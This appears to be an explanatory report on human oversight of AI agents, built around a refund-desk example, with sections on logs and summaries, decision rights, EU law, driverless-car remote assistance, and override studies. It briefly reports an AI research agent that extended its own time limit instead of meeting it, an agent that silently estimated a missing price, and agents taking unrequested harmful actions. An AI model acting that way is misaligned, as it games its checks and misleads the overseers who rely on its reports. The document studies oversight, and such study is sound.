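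A plan is quick to read, and a developer who helped to write it already understands it. But the agent writes the plan before it runs into errors and missing data, and may depart from the plan when it does. Passi and Singh give an example from 2024, when the company Sakana AI was testing an agent for automating research. When experiments exceeded their time limit, the agent edited the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. Someone who had read only a plan to run the experiments within the limit would not have known about this change.

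Developers also took other shortcuts. Some assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests, and some skimmed the agent's reasons and change summaries. Several trusted the agent more when they were working with unfamiliar technology, which is also when they were least able to spot its mistakes. One had released a feature in Go, a language they hadn't known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and deciding that the lines "looked legit". Another developer also read and approved every line, but did so because colleagues would rely on them to know exactly how the code worked.

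The interviews can't show how common these habits are. Twelve of the participants worked for Microsoft, as the researchers did, and people's descriptions of their own reviewing may differ from what they do. The researchers add that longer tasks might require more monitoring, but they defend the shortcuts as necessary adaptations to agents that produce more than anyone can read. *Hedwig* (2026) found a similar tension in a survey of 21 coding-agent users. Thirteen worried about subtle bugs that pass review and 12 about losing their understanding of their own code, yet 11 wanted the agent to check in only at key milestones.

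At a returns desk, a supervisor could also treat the written policy as a proxy for what the agent did. If the policy allows refunds within 30 days, the supervisor may assume the agent is applying that rule and check the policy instead of the refunds.

### Full logs or short summaries

Samir Passi, who helped to analyse the developer interviews, and Singh argue that when builders try to make agents transparent, they tend to display whatever the system can easily produce, without first asking what a person would need to notice. A scrolling list of tool calls, for instance, does little to help a person see that the agent has retained a wrong fact from one of those calls. Passi and Singh cite a study in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages while trying to work out which two birthplaces of US presidents are farthest apart. The messages contained 7,230 words, which would take about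 half an hour to read. Passi and Singh want builders to pick out the cues that let a person recognise a failure while there is still time to act.

Their evidence comes from fieldwork and other people's studies, and they didn't test a better display. Passi also co-wrote the interview study and the paper by Mitchell and colleagues, so the three papers don't independently confirm each other. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues reported a similar complaint from users they observed, who found Magentic-UI's log repetitive and hard to return to after a break. In six of the 12 completed attempts to price aquarium passes, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three of the six participants noticed.

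The best reason to keep a full log is that nobody knows in advance which line will matter. Someone investigating a wrong refund three months later may need a detail that seemed trivial at the time. Participants in the second Magentic-UI study also ranked the full log best for checking an answer, although on average they liked it least.

That study compared three kinds of summary by asking 12 participants to judge answers the agent had already produced, some of them wrong. Participants recognized 39% of the wrong answers as wrong when they had a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to evidence, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable, so a tidy account of the steps may have reassured them instead of helping them check. But the comparison is only suggestive,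 because each kind of summary came with different tasks.

The researchers then built a new interface around requirements and assumptions and tested it with 12 people. Participants found errors faster than with the existing display, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully improve, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. With so few participants, the study could have missed a modest improvement in accuracy. For now, a retailer could expect such a screen to save time, but not to help workers catch more mistakes.

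A deeper problem with summaries is that someone has to decide beforehand what to include, and a cue that exposes one error very well may be useless for another. In the fruit-fly laboratory, a researcher checked one analysis by plotting the positions of a fly's left and right legs. The legs alternate when a fly walks, so the two lines should move in opposite directions, and he could see at a glance if they didn't. But an agent that moved data between two programming languages could shift every label by one video frame, and the plot would still look plausible.

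It makes sense to store the full trace and show the worker a short view, with every line linked to the record behind it. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest comparing summaries with the raw logs to find where they differ. At a returns desk, for example, a program could routinely check that each refund in the summaries also appears in the payment system.

### A screen for the refund case

The table specifies a screen for the day-33 refusal. The dates match the example above, and the other details are invented.

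| What the worker needs to know | What the screen shows | Source |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent read | Bought 1 September, due 5 September, delivered 12 September, refund requested 4 October | Order system, carrier and customer's message |
| Which rule it applied | Refund within 30 days of purchase; version in force since March; request made on day 33 | Policy system and trace |
| What it assumed | The carrier's delay makes no difference. Without the delay, the request would fall on day 26 | Comparison of the dates by a program |
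| Whose permission it had | Standing permission to refuse requests without approval, granted by the head of customer service | Permission settings |
| What it changed | Sent the refusal, closed the case, cancelled the return label | Email, case and shipping systems |
| What she can still undo | She can reopen the case and issue a new label. She can't recall the email but can send a correction | The same systems |
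| What will happen next | The effects of each available choice, and the number of other customers whose parcels came late that week | Programmed rules and carrier |
| How the agent explains the refusal | A closed panel labelled "Generated by the agent, not a record" | Agent |

The line about the delay is the most important. A tired worker might see all four dates on the screen and still not do the subtraction, so a program should do it for her. The retailer can include this line because late parcels are foreseeable. For exceptions that nobody listed in advance, the worker will need the links to the full trace.

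The explanation comes last because a reasonable-sounding account could persuade the worker before she has looked at the dates. It is still worth including because it may reveal a mistake that no other line shows, such as a rule the agent invented.

When the agent looks for information and finds none, the screen should show that. If the carrier has no delivery record, for example, the worker would then know to ask the customer when the parcel came. A blank space could mean that the agent never looked, and an estimated date could be mistaken for a real one, as the youth price was at the aquarium.

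A supervisor who oversees hundreds of refusals needs a different view because she has no time to open each case. She could use a count of refusals in which the parcel arrived late, with links to the individual cases. A sudden rise in that count would alert her to the carrier's delays that week before most of the affected customers had complained.

The layout is partly based on the list of requirements and assumptions that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested, but their participants checked answers to questions researched on the web. Before relying on the layout, the retailer could give some workers the new screen and others the old one, mix refusals already known to be wrong into both queues, and count how many each group notices.

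## Who has the authority to decide

A good screen can show the worker that the day-33 refusal was unfair without giving her any right to change it. That right is decision authority, and people often confuse it with responsibility, accountability and practical ability. Responsibility is a duty that someone takes on in advance, such as reading the refusals each evening. Accountability means having to answer for the result afterwards and bear the consequences. Practical ability is what a person can in fact bring about with the time, information and tools she has. (When Sterz and colleagues call someone morally responsible, they mean something else, namely that blame would be fair.)

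Suppose the retailer makes a worker responsible for reading every refusal before it goes out, and her manager will question her about any complaint. The payment system lets her issue refunds, but the desk's rules reserve exceptions for the team leader, who is away until the afternoon. If she pays the day-33 customer, she exceeds her authority, although the customer deserves the money. If she doesn't, she may have to answer for a complaint she had no authority to prevent. Telling her to be more careful would not help, but the retailer could let her grant small exceptions or make the team leader answer for such complaints.

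The team leader may instead have authority but too little time to use it. If she has authority over 600 refusals a day and time to read only 50, she can't review the other 550.

The agent has permission to pay refunds, but nobody can discipline it or make it pay damages. The retailer therefore needs to name a person responsible for each kind of decision it leaves to the agent. Otherwise a manager may argue, as Air Canada did about its chatbot, that nobody in the company is responsible for the agent's mistake.

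### Decision rights at the refund desk

The table sets out who may decide what. The amounts are illustrative and would suit a retailer whose typical order costs about $60.

| Decision | Agent | Worker | Team leader | Policy owner | If the named person is absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay a refund that the rule allows | Up to $100 | Up to $500 | Up to $2,000 | Any amount | The next person with a high enough limit |
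| Refuse a request outside the rule | Yes, unless the customer gives a new fact | Yes | Yes | Yes | The refusal waits for the next shift if it is doubtful |
| Make an exception for one customer | Only exceptions decided in advance, up to $100 | Up to $100 | Up to $500 | Any amount | A deputy on the rota, with the same limit |
| Honour a false statement by the agent | Up to $100 | Up to $300 | Up to $1,000 | Any amount | A deputy on the rota, with the same limit |
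| Change the rule | No | May propose | May propose | Yes | A named deputy may issue a temporary rule that lapses after 14 days |
| Raise the agent's limits | No | No | No | Yes | Nobody: the limits stay as they are |

The worker's limit is lower for exceptions than for ordinary refunds because an exception depends on her own judgement, and a colleague might reasonably disagree. With an ordinary refund, the policy owner has already decided what should happen and the worker only checks the facts.

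Limits on single payments are easy to get round. An agent that may pay $100 could settle a $270 claim in three payments of $90, so each limit should cover everything paid on an order. Many small decisions can also add up to a large one. If a carrier delays 40 parcels worth $60 each, the worker may grant any one of the refunds, but granting all 40 would cost $2,400 and amount to a new rule. She can reasonably refund the first few customers while the policy owner decides about the rest.

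The last column matters most at night and during holidays. If the retailer names no deputy, the agent's refusal stands until the team leader returns, even though the team leader hasn't read the request. Sending every case to the policy owner at midnight isn't much better. For a refund on a kettle, it is usually enough to tell the customer when a person will decide, as long as someone does decide by then.

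A refused customer might also write again, hoping to reach a more lenient worker. The second worker's limit would allow her to pay, but customers would soon learn to keep trying. The desk could let the first worker's decision stand unless the customer brings a new fact or the team leader reopens the case. The table leaves out stopping the agent because any worker should be able to do that, whatever her refund limit.

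### Blame without control

When an automated process fails, people may hold a worker accountable before they ask what she could have done. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, described this pattern in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In an automated system, Elish argued, the human operator may absorb the blame and so protect the technology and the organisation behind it. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

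1. Many people and components share control over what a complex automated system does.
2. Automation takes over most of the operator's moment-to-moment control, but the operator keeps the formal duty to step in.
3. When the system fails, the public, the press and the law tend to look for the person whose act or omission came last, and that is usually the operator.
4. The operator therefore takes more of the blame than her share of the control would justify, and designers and managers take less.

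One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open, but the light in the control room showed only the command to close it, not its actual position. The operators, working with a control panel that someone else had designed, misjudged the state of the reactor and reduced the flow of emergency cooling water.

The third premise has the weakest support. Elish relied on a few famous accidents and their press coverage, which can show that the pattern exists but not how common it is. In the Air Canada case, the tribunal made the company pay and blamed no employee. Employers usually pay for their workers' mistakes in civil cases, so workers are probably more exposed to unfair blame in disciplinary hearings, the press and criminal cases.

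A harder objection is that an operator with limited control still has some control. In March 2018 an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, could have braked, and watching the road was her job. The NTSB found that she had been looking at her phone. If sharing control always excused the operator, safety drivers would have little reason to stay alert, and the public would lose the protection they are there to provide.

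The objection shows that an operator can deserve blame, but not that she deserves all of it. The NTSB also criticised Uber's weak supervision of its safety drivers and its failure to guard against the complacency that automation encourages. Prosecutors nevertheless found no basis for charging the company, while Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Elish's argument is strongest as a claim about how blame is shared. At the refund desk, a manager who wants to discipline a worker over an unfair refusal should first check whether the worker had the authority, information and time to reverse it. If the worker lacked any of these, at least part of the blame belongs to whoever arranged the work.

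### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act divides the duty of oversight between the provider, which develops a system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. Both duties apply only to systems the Act classifies as high-risk.

Article 14 mostly requires providers to make human intervention possible in practice. According to the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, a provider must build a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can decide not to use it, "disregard, override or reverse" its output, and halt it in a safe state through a stop button or similar procedure. The provider must also enable them to understand the system's limits and stay aware of automation bias. These requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate", so a tool for sorting job applications doesn't need the same controls as a machine that could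 injure someone. For certain systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other bodily features, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though the law allows exceptions for police and border work.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If a deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed may put people's health, safety or fundamental rights at risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the relevant authority without undue delay. This duty falls on the organisation, and neither article gives an individual worker the right to stop the system. Nor does either article mention speed targets or protect a worker whose manager dislikes overrides. A regulator could argue that a worker who fears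 a penalty lacks the necessary "support", but Article 26 doesn't define the word.

These duties don't yet apply. The AI Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as employment, education and access to essential services, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I. The original dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* attributes the delay mainly to missing technical standards, without which companies would have had no settled way to show that they complied. Cooley adds that a model already lawfully on the market before the relevant date can stay on sale without meeting the new duties unless its design changes significantly.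 Some systems with poor controls could therefore remain in use for years.

The Omnibus also softened the Act's general duty on AI literacy. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, organisations must now support their staff's understanding of AI but need not guarantee a particular level. Article 26 still requires competent and trained people for high-risk systems.

Under the EU AI Act, an agent that decides refunds for kettles would not normally be high-risk. Software that the same retailer used to evaluate its workers' performance could be, because Annex III covers employment. The Act might therefore require human oversight of software that measures how fast a worker handles the agent's refusals, but not of the agent itself.

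Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already applies. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. Automatically refusing a loan could be significant enough, but refusing to refund a kettle rarely would be. The right does not cover decisions that a contract requires, that a law authorises or to which the person has explicitly consented. Where an organisation relies on a contract or on consent, the person can still obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

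An organisation can't avoid Article 22 by adding a person who clicks "approve". European data protection authorities said in 2018 guidelines that the person's involvement must be more than a token gesture, and that they must have the authority and competence to change the decision. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the EU's Court of Justice went further and held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it when deciding whether to lend. On that reasoning, Article 22 can still apply when a bank employee has the formal power to ignore the score, if the score largely determines what the bank does.

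Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. The framework covers agents in general and asks organisations to limit what agents can do, allocate responsibility for them among people, and require human approval at important checkpoints, such as before an irreversible action. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's financial regulator, has a runtime framework for agents in finance, which covers controls that operate while an agent is working. The MAS framework is not binding on its own, because MAS binds financial institutions through regulations, directions and notices.

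| Instrument | Whom it addresses | Binding? | Would it cover the refund agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | Providers of high-risk systems | Yes, from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Not normally |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Deployers of high-risk systems | Yes, from the same dates | Not normally |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Organisations that make decisions about people using personal data | Yes, already | Rarely, because the effect is usually too small |
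| Singapore's framework for agentic AI | Organisations that deploy agents | No | Yes, if the retailer chooses to follow it |
| MAS runtime framework | Financial institutions | Not on its own | No |

For most refund desks, then, the retailer's own table of decision rights will matter more than any of these instruments.

### Who decides for a driverless car

Driverless vehicles reverse the usual arrangement, because the person advises and the machine makes the final decision. In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how their remote assistants worked. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, gave a typical answer on behalf of Aurora, which runs driverless trucks. Its assistants can offer information or advice, but the truck acts on a suggestion only if it can find a safe way to do so. At May Mobility, assistants may also approve a manoeuvre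 outside the vehicle's normal permissions, though the vehicle can still reject, adjust or delay it.

According to Waymo's letter to Markey, a car contacts a human assistant when it meets an ambiguous situation, sometimes even when it could confidently proceed. Requests range from checking whether a car is clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle. The car keeps driving and making decisions while it waits, and it resolves the vast majority of requests before anyone answers. If an assistant does answer, the car may use or reject the advice. In Waymo's example, a car delayed taking a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it.

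Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 assistants are on duty for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or roughly one for every 43. About half work in the United States and half in the Philippines. Waymo certifies each assistant for particular kinds of request, and its software limits them to the features they have qualified to use. The refund desk could similarly have the payment system enforce its limits instead of relying on workers to remember them.

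Waymo's Event Response Team, based entirely in the United States, has wider powers. Its members are the company's most experienced assistants, and they respond to collisions, deal with police and passengers, and arrange towing. Specially trained members can also prompt a stopped car to move forward at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles, to clear a lane on a fast road. Waymo says it has never used this tool outside training. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026) reports that Tesla's assistants may take control of a vehicle and drive it at up to 10 mph.

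Assistants can still have considerable influence without driving. After a Waymo car struck a child in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries, an assistant in Michigan called the emergency services and later gave the car directions to the kerb, according to the NTSB. Whether the assistant or the car made a mistake doesn't settle who is accountable for the outcome. CBS News' *Tesla and Waymo executives defend the safety of self-driving cars* quotes the law professor Bryant Walker Smith, who told the Senate: "The companies that develop and deploy AVs are the drivers." On his view, the company is accountable in either case.

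### Whether the car can reject bad advice

All seven companies assured Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. In his report, published on 31 March, he doubts this because of the Austin case, in which a Waymo car passed a stopped school bus after an assistant's wrong answer. He writes that the car relied on the answer, which goes a little further than the NTSB's preliminary account. He also asks whether the assistant held a US driving licence, which fits his wider concern about overseas staff, although this assistant was in Michigan. Markey is seeking new rules for the industry, so his report is an argument for regulation as well as a source of facts.

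His doubt is still reasonable, because the car may be able to detect some kinds of bad advice but not others. If an assistant suggests a path through a cyclist, the car's own sensors can detect the cyclist and give it grounds to refuse. But if the car asks what something is because it can't tell, it may have no way to check the answer. The right to reject advice then gives little protection, and the assistant has in effect made the decision. A retailer would face the same problem if its agent asked a worker whether a photograph showed a faulty kettle and she answered wrongly.

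Waymo could reply that its cars often request help when they already have a good answer, so they can compare it with the one they receive. If the answers differ, a car could stay where it is, at least when wrongly moving would be more dangerous than wrongly staying. Waymo's letter doesn't describe such a rule. It says the company checks in every software release that cars reject unsafe paths as designed, but it gives no results.

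The companies' replies don't give outsiders enough information to settle the question. All seven refused to disclose how often assistants intervene. Waymo also withheld, as confidential business information, any list of crashes or near misses in which remote assistance had played a part. In 2025 it commissioned an independent audit by the testing firm TÜV SÜD, which spent several days at an assistance centre and found that Waymo's practices followed the industry's guidance. The audit is some evidence of good training and procedures, but it doesn't show how often a car accepts a wrong answer. Waymo could measure this in simulation by giving cars deliberately wrong answers of both kinds and publishing the share they reject. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) asked the US road safety regulator to investigate the industry's use of assistants and promised legislation, including reporting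 requirements.

### Authority under speed targets and penalties

A person can keep her formal authority while her employer makes it hard to use. Suppose the refund desk expects a worker to check 40 refusals an hour, or one every 90 seconds. Confirming a refusal takes her less than that, but overriding one takes four minutes, because she has to open the carrier's record, write a reason and correct the case. Six overrides put her 15 minutes, or ten refusals, behind. Nobody has told her not to override, and the table of decision rights hasn't changed, but she will probably notice that confirming refusals keeps her manager happy.

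Penalties can have a similar effect if managers notice one kind of mistake more than another. A mistaken refund appears in the accounts, while a customer who is unfairly refused one may never complain. If the retailer punishes only the mistakes it sees, a cautious worker will learn not to overturn refusals.

Waymo wrote in its letter that it measures its assistants by "correctness and handling time" and "imposes instant decertification for mistakes". A decertified assistant must complete remedial training before returning to live work. These rules could discourage assistants from taking a second look at an unclear image, or encourage it, since an assistant who fears losing her certification has a reason to get the answer right. The effect depends largely on how Waymo treats an assistant who takes too long or wrongly tells a car to wait, which Waymo doesn't explain in the letter. According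 to the letter, assistants can log out for a break whenever they are tired, and the system then reassigns their tasks. No published evidence connects the targets to the error in Austin.

Other companies describe a gentler response to mistakes. Tesla takes an assistant off active duty for coaching if an audit finds a gap in her knowledge. Aurora says it investigates why an error occurred and may change its tools or procedures. It also forbids retaliation against employees who report fatigue or safety concerns, but that doesn't necessarily protect someone who made a slow or unpopular decision. None of the companies published error rates for its assistants, so nobody can say which approach works best.

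Speed still matters, because a car waiting for an answer may be blocking a road and refund customers want their money. The retailer could keep a time target for the whole queue but leave overrides out of each worker's average time, so that one careful decision doesn't count against the worker. It could also have someone check the overrides and a random sample of confirmed refusals to find mistakes in both.

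The same sample would help the retailer see whether its workers can use their authority in practice. If the retailer tightens the speed target and overrides fall while the agent produces as many unfair refusals as before, workers have probably stopped using a power they still formally have.

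## Overriding the agent

A worker with the authority and time to override the agent can still make the results worse. She will reverse some of the agent's unfair refusals, but occasionally she will reverse a fair one because a customer was persuasive or she misread a date. Review is worth having only if it prevents more harm than it causes.

### When review reduces errors

Suppose an agent gets a share e of its decisions wrong. The reviewer's catch rate, c, is the share of those wrong decisions that she notices and corrects. Her false-override rate, f, is the share of the agent's correct decisions that she replaces with wrong ones. After review, the remaining errors are the ones she missed plus the ones she introduced:

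final error rate = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f

If an agent's error rate without review is e, and a reviewer corrects a share c of its errors but replaces a share f of its correct outputs with wrong ones, review lowers the error rate only when ec is greater than (1 − e)f, or equivalently when c is greater than f(1 − e)/e.

If an agent makes 1,000 refund decisions and gets 5% of them wrong, it makes 50 errors. A worker who wrongly reverses 2% of the 950 correct decisions adds 19 more. Her overrides reduce the total number of errors only if she also corrects more than 19 of the original 50, or 38%.

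| Catch rate | Errors corrected | Errors missed | Errors added | Final error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 50 | 0 | 5.0% |
| 30% | 15 | 35 | 19 | 5.4% |
| 38% | 19 | 31 | 19 | 5.0% |
| 60% | 30 | 20 | 19 | 3.9% |

Review becomes harder to justify as the agent improves. If the agent were wrong only 1% of the time, it would make 10 errors per 1,000 decisions. The same worker would add about 20, so the error rate would double even if she caught all 10. The retailer could instead send her only the decisions most likely to be wrong. If a third of the refusals involving late parcels are unfair and she reviews only those refusals, she needs to catch just over 4% of the unfair ones to reduce errors overall.

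The formula treats a missed error and a false override as equally harmful, which they often aren't. If an unfair refusal does five times as much harm as a mistaken refund, the worker in the table needs to catch only 7.6% of the errors. The formula also assumes that she properly corrects every error she catches. If she pays the wrong amount in one out of five corrected cases, the break-even catch rate rises from 38% to 47.5%. The formula also leaves out the cost of her time and treats c and f as fixed, although both probably change over a shift.

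If a wrong override does as much harm as a right one prevents, review helps exactly when more than half of the overrides are right. A retailer can check this without knowing the agent's error rate, by having a second person re-examine a sample of overrides. But a worker who makes one correct override a month would pass this test even if she missed nearly all of the agent's errors, so the retailer also has to find out what she misses.

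### A test with 1,053 people

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (7 August 2026) reports a large measurement of catch rates. Anthropic develops the Claude models and sells Claude Code, a coding agent that used to ask for the user's permission before many actions. In auto mode, a classifier (a program that sorts actions into acceptable and unacceptable) makes most of these permission decisions instead. It checks for actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment.

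Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work in a test environment. They knew they were taking part in a coding study but weren't told which behaviour it would measure. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no damage because only the text had changed.

The testers rejected the dangerous command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers rejected only six that auto mode allowed, so adding their judgement to auto mode would have raised the number caught from 937 to 943, and 110 would still have got past both. The testers also rejected fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat.

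The decline is consistent with fatigue or habit, but some of it may reflect who was still being tested late in a session. Testers who click through prompts quickly reach the fiftieth prompt sooner, and Anthropic doesn't report whether it placed the dangerous command at random.

If 5% of commands were dangerous and both kinds of mistake were equally harmful, a reviewer who caught 13.6% of them would have to reject fewer than about 0.7% of the safe commands to do more good than harm. The real figures would differ because dangerous commands are presumably much rarer than that and can do far more damage than a needless rejection. Anthropic doesn't report how many safe commands the testers or the classifier rejected in the study, so nobody outside the company can do this calculation for either.

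There are other reasons for caution. Anthropic ran the study on its own product and had a commercial interest in fewer interruptions. The testers weren't risking their own projects, which may have made them careless, although they also knew that someone was evaluating them. Coding prompts also differ from refund cases, because a worker at the returns desk knows the policy and can look up a delivery date, while a tester had to recognise a dangerous line of code in the middle of another task. The study is good evidence that people can become very poor reviewers of frequent technical prompts, but it doesn't provide a catch rate for other kinds of work.

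In Anthropic's usage data from real work, users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. That could be exactly right if at least 97% of the commands are safe, so it is more informative that many users have chosen to see fewer prompts. About 62% have either used a mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. By contrast, users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval. This suggests that people read the plans, though a rejection may only mean that the user wants something different.

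Anthropic also examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. In 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode, the agent took a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested. This is weaker evidence than the controlled study because users chose their own mode and may have done riskier work in one than in the other, and because a model graded the harm.

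### Do overrides improve results?

A dangerous command is wrong no matter who reviews it, but in many other decisions nobody can tell at the time whether the person or the system is right. The best field evidence on overriding in such cases comes from studies of earlier predictive tools, which produced a score or a recommendation but took no action themselves. Most of the data in the studies below predate today's agents by several years.

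*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied 62 bail judges in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States between October 2016 and March 2020. For each of 37,855 cases, an algorithm scored the risk that the defendant would miss a court date or be arrested again before trial, and recommended release or detention. The judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain, or 18% overall.

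A lenient judge and a strict one release different numbers of people, so the researchers compared the judges with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, they compared her results with what would have happened if the court had released the 80% with the lowest risk scores. Some of those people had stayed in jail, so nobody knew how they would have behaved if released. But the court assigned judges to cases more or less at random within each shift, and some judges released almost everyone with a low score. The researchers used these lenient judges' results to estimate the missing outcomes.

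An estimated 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. On average, overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. About 69% of the judges did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of defendants at random, although the margin of error is wide and the true share could be closer to 40%. The judges had been detaining some of the safer defendants and releasing some of the riskier ones, so 15.9% of the people they released missed court or were arrested again, compared with an estimated 14.7% if everybody had been released.

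The law allowed judges in this court to consider only these risks, which weakens the objection that judges care about other things too. The pattern also held when the researchers analyzed missed court dates, new arrests and new violent arrests separately. The objection would have more force at a returns desk that wants its workers to show compassion. If a worker there refunded a bereaved customer on day 45, scoring her against the 30-day rule would count her kindness as an error, even though she hadn't made a bad prediction.

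Recruiters showed a similar pattern. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 firms that had introduced an online test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. The test rated each applicant green, yellow or red, and managers could ignore it. An override meant hiring someone while a better-rated applicant from the same pool went without a job. Managers whose override rate was one standard deviation higher hired people who stayed 6% to 7% less time. By the paper's reasoning, the managers who overrode the test most should have ended up with better staff if they did so only when they knew something useful. Short stays mattered to the firms because half of the workers who left did so within about 99 days, after weeks of paid training.

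The evidence is weaker than for the judges, because the researchers saw who was hired but not who received an offer. A manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green one had declined would wrongly appear to have overridden the test. The researchers partly addressed this by tracking better-rated applicants who were passed over at first and hired later. Those passed over for red applicants stayed about 12% to 14% longer than the reds hired first. Greens passed over for yellows stayed only 4% longer, a difference too small to be sure of. In firms with output data, the researchers found no sign that managers had accepted shorter stays in exchange for higher output.

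Child-welfare hotline workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did use overrides to correct a tool's mistakes. The tool, introduced in August 2016, scored each reported family from 1 to 20 to help workers decide which reports to investigate. Workers needed a supervisor's approval to leave the highest-risk cases, labeled "mandatory", uninvestigated. The county later discovered that a fault had fed wrong inputs, often zeros, into some of the scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and checked what the workers had done with the wrong ones.

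When a case carried a mandatory label, workers sent it for investigation 66% of the time, but only 57% of the time when the label was a mistake. They were better at spotting scores that were too low. Among cases showing a middle score of 11 to 15, they sent almost 60% of those with a higher true score for investigation, and around 30% of the others. Social workers who visited the families opened a case for more than half of those whose scores had been too low and 15% of the rest, so the extra investigations seem to have been well chosen.

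These figures don't show how often workers caught errors, because a family with a wrongly high score could still need a visit for reasons the tool didn't measure. The workers also accepted many wrong labels, and in the middle of the scale they treated correct scores and overly high ones much the same. Still, their decisions matched the correct scores, which they had never seen, more closely than the wrong ones they were shown.

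### What people knew that the tool did not

Angelova and colleagues compared bail judges with an algorithm that was working as intended, while De-Arteaga and colleagues examined whether child-welfare workers noticed when a tool had broken down. Someone who is good at noticing faulty predictions could easily be bad at improving on sound ones. The child-welfare workers' success therefore doesn't show that they would have beaten the tool if it had worked.

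The workers also had better information. They could hear the call and open the records the tool should have drawn on, so they could see a family's history even when the tool counted it as zero. They had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. The bail judges generally decided from a short report before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes, and nothing in the report could confirm how a defendant would behave.

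The judges had what researchers call "private information", which the algorithm lacked, such as the detailed charges and notes by court staff. Some judges used it better than others. To test this, Angelova and colleagues built a model of each group of judges that predicted their decisions only from facts the algorithm also had. The better judges outperformed the model of themselves, so the private information must have helped them. The weaker judges did worse than their model, which suggests that the private information mostly added noise to their decisions.

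In a survey, the better judges placed more importance on mental health, drug use and money when setting bail, while the weaker judges placed more importance on demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also became harsher towards low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had committed a serious violent crime while on release. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in the courts, treats the findings about the better judges as only suggestive because there were just 62 judges in all.

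People may also follow a recommendation because it protects them from blame. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, compared bail cases in which judges did and didn't receive an algorithm's recommendation. In borderline cases, lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40%. Albright thinks the judges may have felt safer being lenient when they could blame the algorithm if something went wrong. This motive, like the speed targets and penalties at the refund desk, makes a low override rate weak evidence that workers agree with the agent.

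The retailer can reasonably expect the most from overrides that rest on a fact the worker can point to. The late parcel on day 33 resembles the faulty child-welfare scores, because she can check the carrier's record. If she overrides because a customer sounded honest about how the kettle broke, she is closer to a judge guessing at future behaviour. The desk could ask for a brief reason with each override, such as "parcel late" or "customer credible", and later compare how often each kind was right. It should count overrides made out of compassion separately, since nobody can check those against a delivery date.

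Another option is to give the agent the information before it decides. George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021) discusses an experiment on overrides at a car-parts retailer and suggests letting buyers choose which products to stock, then having the algorithm allocate the stock to the shops. Refund workers could similarly record that a customer had phoned on day 28 before the agent applies the rule. This works only for information that someone anticipated and provided a field for.

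### Replace the reviewer or redesign the job?

Anthropic responded to poor reviewing by taking most of the reviewing away from people. On 14 August 2026, it made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans, and in a 22 October update to its article it announced the same default for most other Claude apps. If auto mode's classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code starts asking the user again.

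An August 2026 paper by Mitchell and colleagues addresses the same problem but proposes nearly the opposite. They argue that people review badly because developers have built the work around the agent, and that using agents for long periods weakens the attention and skill that reviewing requires. They want developers and employers to redesign the job. A reviewer might record her own decision before she sees the agent's, or judge a finished batch of related changes instead of approving each step. Employers would move people between tasks, enforce breaks, drop targets that reward fast approval, and make sure the reviewer doesn't gain from approving.

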